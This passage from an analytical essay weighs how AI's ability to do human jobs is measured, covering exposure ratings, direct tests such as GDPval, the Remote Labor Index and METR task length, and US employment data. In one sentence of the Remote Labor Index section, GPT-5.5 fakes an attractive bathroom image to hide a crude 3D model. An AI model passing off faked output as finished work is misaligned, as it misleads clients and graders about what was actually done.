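| Healthcare practitioners | 62% | 64.9% | 40% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 69.0% | 20% |
| Production | 26% | 67.9% | 18% |
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |

The 69% pass rate for repair workers covers only the minority of their tasks that GPT-4 classified as having some part a language model could do, while the 49.8% for lawyers covers most of their work. Across all 22 job families, AI tended to do worse on the tested tasks when GPT-4 had classified a larger share of the family's work as suitable for AI (a correlation of −0.86).

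The ratings may still rank the two occupations correctly. GPT-5 was told to match each problem's difficulty to the education and training that the occupation usually requires, so the lawyers' problems were probably harder than the mechanics'. The graders also differed, and lawyers may expect more of a minimally acceptable answer than mechanics do, since a small slip in a contract can be expensive. Legal problems took people longer, about ten hours on average compared with about five for repair problems, but by the study's pooled estimate this accounts for only about two of the 19 percentage points between them.

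The last column restores the familiar order, with desk work at the top and construction at the bottom. This does not confirm the exposure ratings, because the order comes almost entirely from the screen, which is itself an exposure rating. A real check would compare pass rates for tasks with large and small predicted savings, and would include some of the tasks GPT-4 rejected. GPT-4 sorted the tasks into five bands by predicted savings, the highest for more than 75%, but the team used the bands only to decide which tasks to keep.

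A pass may also cover only part of a task. For "train people in computer system use", the problem was to design a training session, so a model could pass without teaching anyone. The instructions for GPT-5's check addressed this with an example, in which writing a procedure for helping a client to eat covers at most 10% of a home health aide's task of helping clients with daily living. Some planning problems evidently still got through the check, so the 38% looks too high. But the models could only write text, without tools, so the study does not count work that a present-day agent might do with a browser and a spreadsheet.

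### Would a worker save half the time?

The MIT pass mark is stricter than the exposure threshold in one respect, since an answer that needs editing fails even if it would save the worker hours. At least 90% of answers scored 4 or more, so at least 30% were useful but needed edits. Only some of those would satisfy the 2023 rubric, because a 4 means major edits and a 6 means minor ones.

The pass mark is more lenient in another respect, because it doesn't count the time a worker would spend writing the prompt and checking the answer. If a worker who gets a bad answer does the whole task by hand, as in the earlier example, a pass rate of 60% halves the time for a 90-minute task only if prompting and checking take nine minutes or less. With a pass rate of 71%, the limit is about 19 minutes. For a short task such as writing a restaurant bill, describing the bill to a chatbot and checking its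 arithmetic might well take longer than writing it by hand.

The 2023 raters had to guess whether workers would save half their time, and the only way to find out is to time them. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which workers or tasks get AI, then compare the time taken and the quality of the work. Without random assignment, people would tend to use AI for the tasks it suits best, and the savings would look too large.

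The 50% time saving that an E1 label requires is about four times the average saving in the call-centre research that Murugan and colleagues cite. Workers in that research resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, which amounts to 13% less time per issue. This is an average over whole calls, so the assistant may have halved the time for one part of a call, such as finding an answer, and saved nothing on the rest.

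### Finished work set against a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can produce the documents and files that professionals deliver. Its tasks come from the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, and the usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

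The scores rose quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts usually found the models' work at least as good as the professional's, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 could do 84.9% of the work in those occupations. The score also doesn't measure how bad the other 15% was, because a report that loses narrowly on style counts the same as one with an invented figure.

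The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from workers on the platform Upwork, including animations, architectural plans, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human reviewers decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

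When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives an earlier top score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this score covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the testing was complete.

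GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other, which uses freelance projects. Both measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the standard is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The work is very different, however. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software and judge the result by eye or ear. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, along with photorealistic pictures of it. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still considered the prongs that hold the stone unprofessional.

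Direct tests give estimates of AI capability that vary at least as much as those from exposure studies. GPT-5.5's two scores differ 13-fold, while the Iceberg Index and McKinsey's estimate differ fourfold. But anyone with access to the ring files can open them and see what went wrong. Conflicting exposure scores can't be checked this way, because they are opinions about a sentence describing a task and there is no finished work to inspect.

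### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long people take to do them. According to Mertens and colleagues, the original 2025 study used 170 software and research tasks to estimate the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Appel and colleagues used this idea in their analysis of Claude's logs.

The measure works well if success falls steeply as tasks get longer. In METR's data, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks therefore succeeds about 25% of the time on ten-hour tasks. In the MIT study's pooled data, the same increase lowers the log-odds by only 0.27, so success would fall from 50% to 43%.

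With a slope that shallow, the 50% point is a poor summary of ability. If a new model raises the log-odds of success by 0.1 at every task length, a 50% chance of success becomes 52.5%. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then grows by 24% with METR's slope but more than doubles with the MIT slope, even though the new model is only slightly better than the old one. Mertens and colleagues find that the feasible task length doubles every 2.7 months in their data, but because this measure is so sensitive to small improvements, they prefer to describe progress by the rise in success rates, eight to ten percentage points a year.

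It is unclear why the slopes differ so much. One possible reason is that METR's tasks tend to have one right answer, such as finding a particular bug, whereas several versions of a staff schedule may be acceptable. Errors in the graders' estimates of task length would flatten the slope, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference.

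The 700-word limit on answers is another possible cause. Mertens and colleagues argue that it should have hurt the models most on long tasks and so made the slope steeper. But the limit may instead have flattened the slope if graders lowered their expectations. One task, which would take a person a week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer. A grader who sees a tidy outline may accept it without edits, even though a week of work would include settling the budget and persuading managers to take part.

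On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety reports that models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. METR's measure is therefore good evidence about software work, but completing four-hour programming tasks does not necessarily mean a model can do four hours of an architect's work.

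### What each method can support

The table compares these methods with rated exposure and observed use.

| Method | Who judges | What is attempted | Coverage | Context supplied | Cost | Ceiling | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated exposure | People or language models | Nothing | Nearly all occupations | One sentence per task | Very low | Full credit once half the time is saved | Raters expect AI to help with this work |
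| Observed use | Users, by coming back | Whatever users bring | One platform's users | Real files and follow-up questions | Low for the platform's owner | Depends on the formula | People find AI worth using for this |
| MIT study | One experienced worker per problem | Short written problems | 6,648 screened tasks | Everything needed, in about 150 words | High | Better than an average worker | Workers would accept its written answers to well-specified problems |
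| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | Professional work products | 44 occupations | A request and reference files | High | Winning or tying every comparison | Its products match a professional's on such tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Three trained reviewers | Whole freelance projects | 240 projects | Client's brief and files | Very high | Success on every project | Clients would accept its work on such projects |
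| METR's task length | Mostly fixed right answers | Software and research tasks | 170 tasks in the 2025 study | Complete instructions | High | The longest tasks in the set | It completes half of such tasks at a given length |
| Controlled trial | A clock, plus graders for quality | Workers' tasks, with and without AI | Usually one kind of work | Whatever the trial allows | High | Time saved cannot exceed 100% | These workers finish sooner with this tool |

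No row is best for every purpose. The Remote Labor Index is more useful to someone who wants to know whether AI can animate an advertisement, but an official who has to rank 900 occupations for a training programme can't wait for 900 direct tests. Direct tests can also cost far more. Dominski and colleagues paid about $520 for three models to rate every task in O\*NET, while the Remote Labor Index allows Fable 5 up to $150 per project, or $36,000 for all 240, excluding pay for the human reviewers.

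### Weaknesses of direct tests

Direct tests cover a narrow, non-random range of work. The Remote Labor Index draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, physical work, or results that take months to judge. It therefore contains no tutoring or customer service, which may be easier for AI than 3D design. Even a perfect measurement of AI's success on these 240 projects would be a poor estimate of its success at remote work as a whole, let alone all work.

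Test tasks are also better defined than real ones. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. The museum's membership officer might be told only that renewals are down. Before writing any letters, the officer has to find out who left, notice that half the addresses are out of date, and learn from a colleague that the price went up in spring. An AI that gets all of this in a test's instructions has much less of the job left to do.

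Grading mistakes matter most at the ends of the scale. If graders wrongly reject one good answer in ten, even a model whose answers are all good will score only 90%. If they wrongly accept one bad project in 20, a model that fails every project will score 5%, twice the Remote Labor Index's best result at launch. The index's reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is high but leaves room for errors of this size when successes are rare. The MIT study had barely more than five grades per problem, so nearly every answer had a single grader. The team threw out and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected because of careless or contradictory responses.

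Using AI graders instead of people makes the problem worse, in a way that is directly relevant to exposure scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the finished files and decides whether a client would accept them. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on four earlier systems, then tested it on two new models.

| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the AI judge |
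|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its estimates of success were more than twice as high as people's. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The language models that produce exposure scores see no output at all, so their estimates of success are probably no more accurate than this judge's.

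Results also depend on the setup around the model. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the work until it improved. It also raised the budget from $30 per project at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from better tools and more money. Testing agents with this setup is a fair way to estimate what AI can do now, but the rise is a poor measure of how much the models alone improved.

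Different testers can also get very different results from nominally the same test. OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the benchmark and reports 69% and 60% for the same models. The versions may well differ in their tasks or scoring, but a reader who saw only one pair of figures would still get the wrong idea of how far apart the models are, or of how close they are to finishing the work.

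Finally, successful tests wear out. With scores around 85%, GDPval has little room left to show progress against human professionals, and OpenAI did not include it in the results tables for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis keeps its version useful by comparing models with one another instead. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, on a scale where the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 1600. Elo ratings, which come from chess, translate a difference of d points into an expected share of wins:

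expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 266-point lead means that graders can be expected to prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82% of the time. The scale has no upper limit, so it can still measure progress after AI has passed human professionals. But the ratings no longer show how capable the models are in absolute terms. If every model on the list became equally more capable, the ratings would stay the same, just as standardised exposure scores would.

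Harder tests can replace those that are no longer useful, but the old and new tests may rank models differently. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, in which models work on simulated multi-week projects with thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, where it took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. It may have been less capable on the shorter tasks, or it may only have stopped too early.

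## Whether employment data reveal capability

Employers' decisions might be better evidence of AI capability than any test because employers, unlike graders, lose money when they rely on a bad AI system. Many researchers compare employment in jobs with high and low exposure scores, and readers use the results to argue for opposite conclusions about AI's abilities.

Some argue that AI must be much weaker than exposure scores imply, because total employment in exposed jobs has not fallen much nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. They reason that a chatbot subscription costs a tiny fraction of a salary, so if AI could do half of an accountant's work, some firm would cut its accounting staff and undercut its rivals, which would then have to do the same.

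Others infer AI's capability from hiring data. Employers see how AI performs on their own work, and they now hire fewer young people in exposed jobs. Proponents argue that employers would be unlikely to do this unless AI could do much of what new recruits used to do.

### Why employment tests several things at once

Both arguments omit the steps between what AI can do and how many people firms employ. Firms have to adopt the AI, and adoption alone may change little. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, cite Danish research in which nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported their use, with no measurable effect on earnings. They also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to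 match.

The exposure scores also have to be right. If they put many of the affected jobs in the "unexposed" group, employment may fall equally in both groups, and a comparison will then show no effect of AI.

Demand matters at least as much. Suppose 1,000 translators each translate one document a day for $300, wages are the only cost, and competition passes every saving on to customers.

| | Documents per translator per day | Price | Documents ordered per day | Translators needed |
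|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | $300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strong AI, orders rise as the price falls | 4 | $75 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Weak AI, orders stay the same | 1.25 | $240 | 1,000 | 800 |

The strong system quadruples each translator's output and costs nobody a job, while the weak one eliminates a fifth of the jobs. More generally, if AI multiplies output per worker by A and the price falls by the same factor, employment changes by this factor:

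change in employment = A^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is 1, employment stays the same whatever A is, so employment data contain no information about how much the AI helps. If ε is above 1, a better system increases employment.

Finally, employment depends on how tasks fit together in a job. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which every task in a job has to go well for the job to produce anything of value. Employment in such a job may not change until AI has reached all of the tasks. The museum in the earlier example still needs a membership officer if AI writes every letter but cannot greet visitors. The kind of task matters too. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, describe research in which David Autor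 and Neil Thompson find that employment tends to fall when technology takes over a job's simpler tasks and to rise when it takes over the expert ones, because more people can then do what remains. An AI system that could do the harder half of a job might therefore increase employment in it.

### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known evidence of falling employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at a fixed set of firms and sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's 2023 beta scores. Their August 2026 update includes data through June 2026.

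The data show no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

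The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and does not appear where they mostly work through tasks with it. This pattern is the best evidence in the study that AI is doing work recruits used to do, since there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates or remote work would produce it.

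Several of the team's own checks make the result harder to interpret. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall began more than two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pandemic gain had fully reversed by that month, and that a return to normal would have stopped there instead of continuing for another 17 points.

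Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. It is unclear which figure is better. If pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, the adjustment removes a rival explanation, but if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it removes part of AI's effect. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national census survey, compared with 13 in the payroll sample, though the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

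When the team replaces the 2023 scores with five alternatives, young people's employment still falls by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Two of the alternatives, the 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning and the index by Felten and colleagues, are older than ChatGPT. The team counts this check in its favour, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to infer capability. If such different scores all produce the same employment pattern, the pattern cannot show which of them is right about what AI can do. The pattern may recur simply because all the scores separate office jobs from other jobs.

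### A decline that started too early

Frank, Javadian Sabet and their co-authors doubt that AI caused the trouble in exposed jobs. They used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk than others. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after the launch instead of rising faster. Programmers got an AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, in June 2022, but the risk also rose early for office staff and engineers, who had nothing similar.

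Interest rates fit the timing of the setback in AI-exposed jobs better than ChatGPT's release does. In a model that omits interest rates, these jobs show a large and highly significant setback after the release. Once Frank and colleagues allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, adding terms for AI exposure after the release explains almost nothing more.

The payroll study, by contrast, suggests that interest rates do not explain the gap for young workers. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the gap unchanged at 18 points, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. The two studies also count different people. Graduates who have never been hired usually cannot claim unemployment insurance,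 so a hiring freeze could harm young workers without appearing in the claims data. AI may well have contributed to the later decline in young workers' employment, but something else was already affecting the same jobs.

### What the household surveys add

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to those with none. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed workers since ChatGPT's release, and the small difference between the groups is indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so a doubling of white-collar unemployment from 3% to 6% would have been visible. The result rules out mass displacement, but AI could still be capable of much of the work in jobs where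 firms kept their staff.

Each month, about 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation, and that share has been stable. But the share starting one in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. The drop is barely statistically significant, and there is none for workers over 25. Massenkoff and McCrory add that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school.

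Dominski and colleagues used the same survey with their own exposure scores, which rise as AI moves from chatbots to agents. They compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, in occupations with similar workforces. Exposure one standard deviation higher, about 12 points out of 100, was associated with no significant change in total employment or unemployment, but with about 8% fewer workers under 30. The same comparison for years before generative AI shows no such decline. Much of the 8% decline comes from the first two quarters of 2026, since comparisons ending in 2025 show declines of between 3% and 5%.

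The occupations that contribute most to the estimate are not those where the team's scores rose most. Office and administrative support accounts for 42% of it, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, whose exposure rose more than any other group's, account for 2%. If falling employment measured AI's ability, AI would be far better at answering customers than at writing software, the reverse of what the scores indicate. Demand is a more likely explanation, because firms may order more software when it becomes cheaper, while the number of complaints a company has to answer is limited.

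Growth in less exposed jobs can also enlarge the estimate and make AI look more capable. Occupations whose exposure rose less than average account for about two-fifths of the estimated decline among young workers. For example, registered nurses contribute as much as customer service representatives to the estimate for young people without degrees, because the number of young nurses without degrees grew.

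The team's results have changed between versions. Lund and colleagues describe an earlier version, with data to early 2025, in which employment fell and unemployment rose in highly exposed occupations overall. The November 2026 version, which uses revised scores and covers a longer period, shows neither change. Anyone who had taken the earlier result as proof of AI's capability would now have to withdraw that claim, even though AI had become more capable in the meantime.

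Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, measure exposure with the 2023 scores and adoption with the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Since language models arrived, the chances of finding work have fallen more for unemployed people from jobs that rank high on both measures than for other unemployed people, while job losses have differed little between groups. They also find that workers in exposed jobs have become more likely to change what they do within the same job. If AI takes over some of a worker's tasks and the worker moves on to others, headcounts will not change, however well the AI performs.

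### How much depends on the scores

The choice of rater can change the result even when everything else stays the same. Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effect on the labour market separately with exposure scores from three language models, whose average scores differed 3.6-fold. In data on individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In data on counties, the estimate was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive with another's. The positive estimate was not statistically significant, so the results do not establish opposite effects. But a researcher studying the same counties in the same years could have reported either that AI harms employment or that there was no detectable harm, depending on which model's scores they used.

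Single scores are also poor at predicting who becomes unemployed. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a decade of exposure and automation scores against monthly unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020. They defined risk for each occupational group, state and month:

unemployment risk = claimants / (claimants + employed workers)

The best single score, from a 2016 study of automation, explained 10.7% of the variation in risk, and all the scores together explained 29.8%. A model with workers' education and skills, the state, the year and the season explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%.

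In their 2025 paper, Frank and colleagues take the gain as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment. The gain is weak evidence about the abilities of current AI, because the data end two years before ChatGPT. The scores they combined include the 2023 scores, which describe models that did not exist in the period the data cover. The claims data also distinguish only broad occupational groups. A dozen scores together can identify most of those groups, so the gain may reflect other causes of higher unemployment in construction than in law.

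The same paper warns that employment data can miss job losses. Across states and occupations, the correlation between an occupation's share of employment and its unemployment risk is only −0.13. In Nebraska, both rose for computer and mathematical workers. An occupation can grow even as employers replace many of its workers with people who have different skills.

### Which patterns would be informative

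Employment data would be much better evidence of capability if researchers also had data on output. Suppose an insurer introduces AI for claims processing in some of its offices, chosen at random. A year later, those offices handle the same number of claims with 40% fewer staff, while errors, appeals and payments to outside contractors have not risen. This would be hard to explain unless AI was doing a large part of the work to the insurer's standard. Without random selection, the evidence would be weaker, because firms that adopt AI may already have been planning to shrink.

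In economy-wide employment data, the most informative pattern would be a change that follows a particular new AI ability. If AI agents learned to operate accounting software, for instance, hiring should fall first in bookkeeping and not in office jobs that never use such software. Seeing the same pattern in countries with different interest rates would make a common economic cause less likely. The size of the fall would still be only a rough measure of the agents' capability, because it would also depend on demand.

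Stable employment is informative about AI capability only under conditions that few occupations meet today. For example, a tax office has to process a fixed number of returns, so cheaper processing does not create more work. If nearly all tax offices had used AI for three years, were free to cut staff, and still needed as many clerks per return as before, the AI they started with probably could not do the clerks' work.

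Even a very capable system would take time to show up in employment data. Dominski and colleagues estimate that a new kind of AI comes into wide use at work four to eight months after its release. Staff numbers then adjust slowly if firms do not dismiss anyone. If a third of employers adopted an AI that could do all the work in an occupation, and stopped replacing the 20% of staff who leave each year, employment in the occupation would fall by less than 7% in the first year and by a total of 12% after two. Hiring at those firms would stop at once, so young people would feel the effect first. They would also feel it first if the firms had stopped hiring because of high interest rates, or because managers wrongly expected AI to do the work.

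Hiring data might reveal a new ability within a year or two, while data on total employment might take three years or more. By then the system will be long out of date. Frank, Javadian Sabet and their co-authors note that since 2024, the length of tasks that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months. At that pace, it would double eight times in two years.
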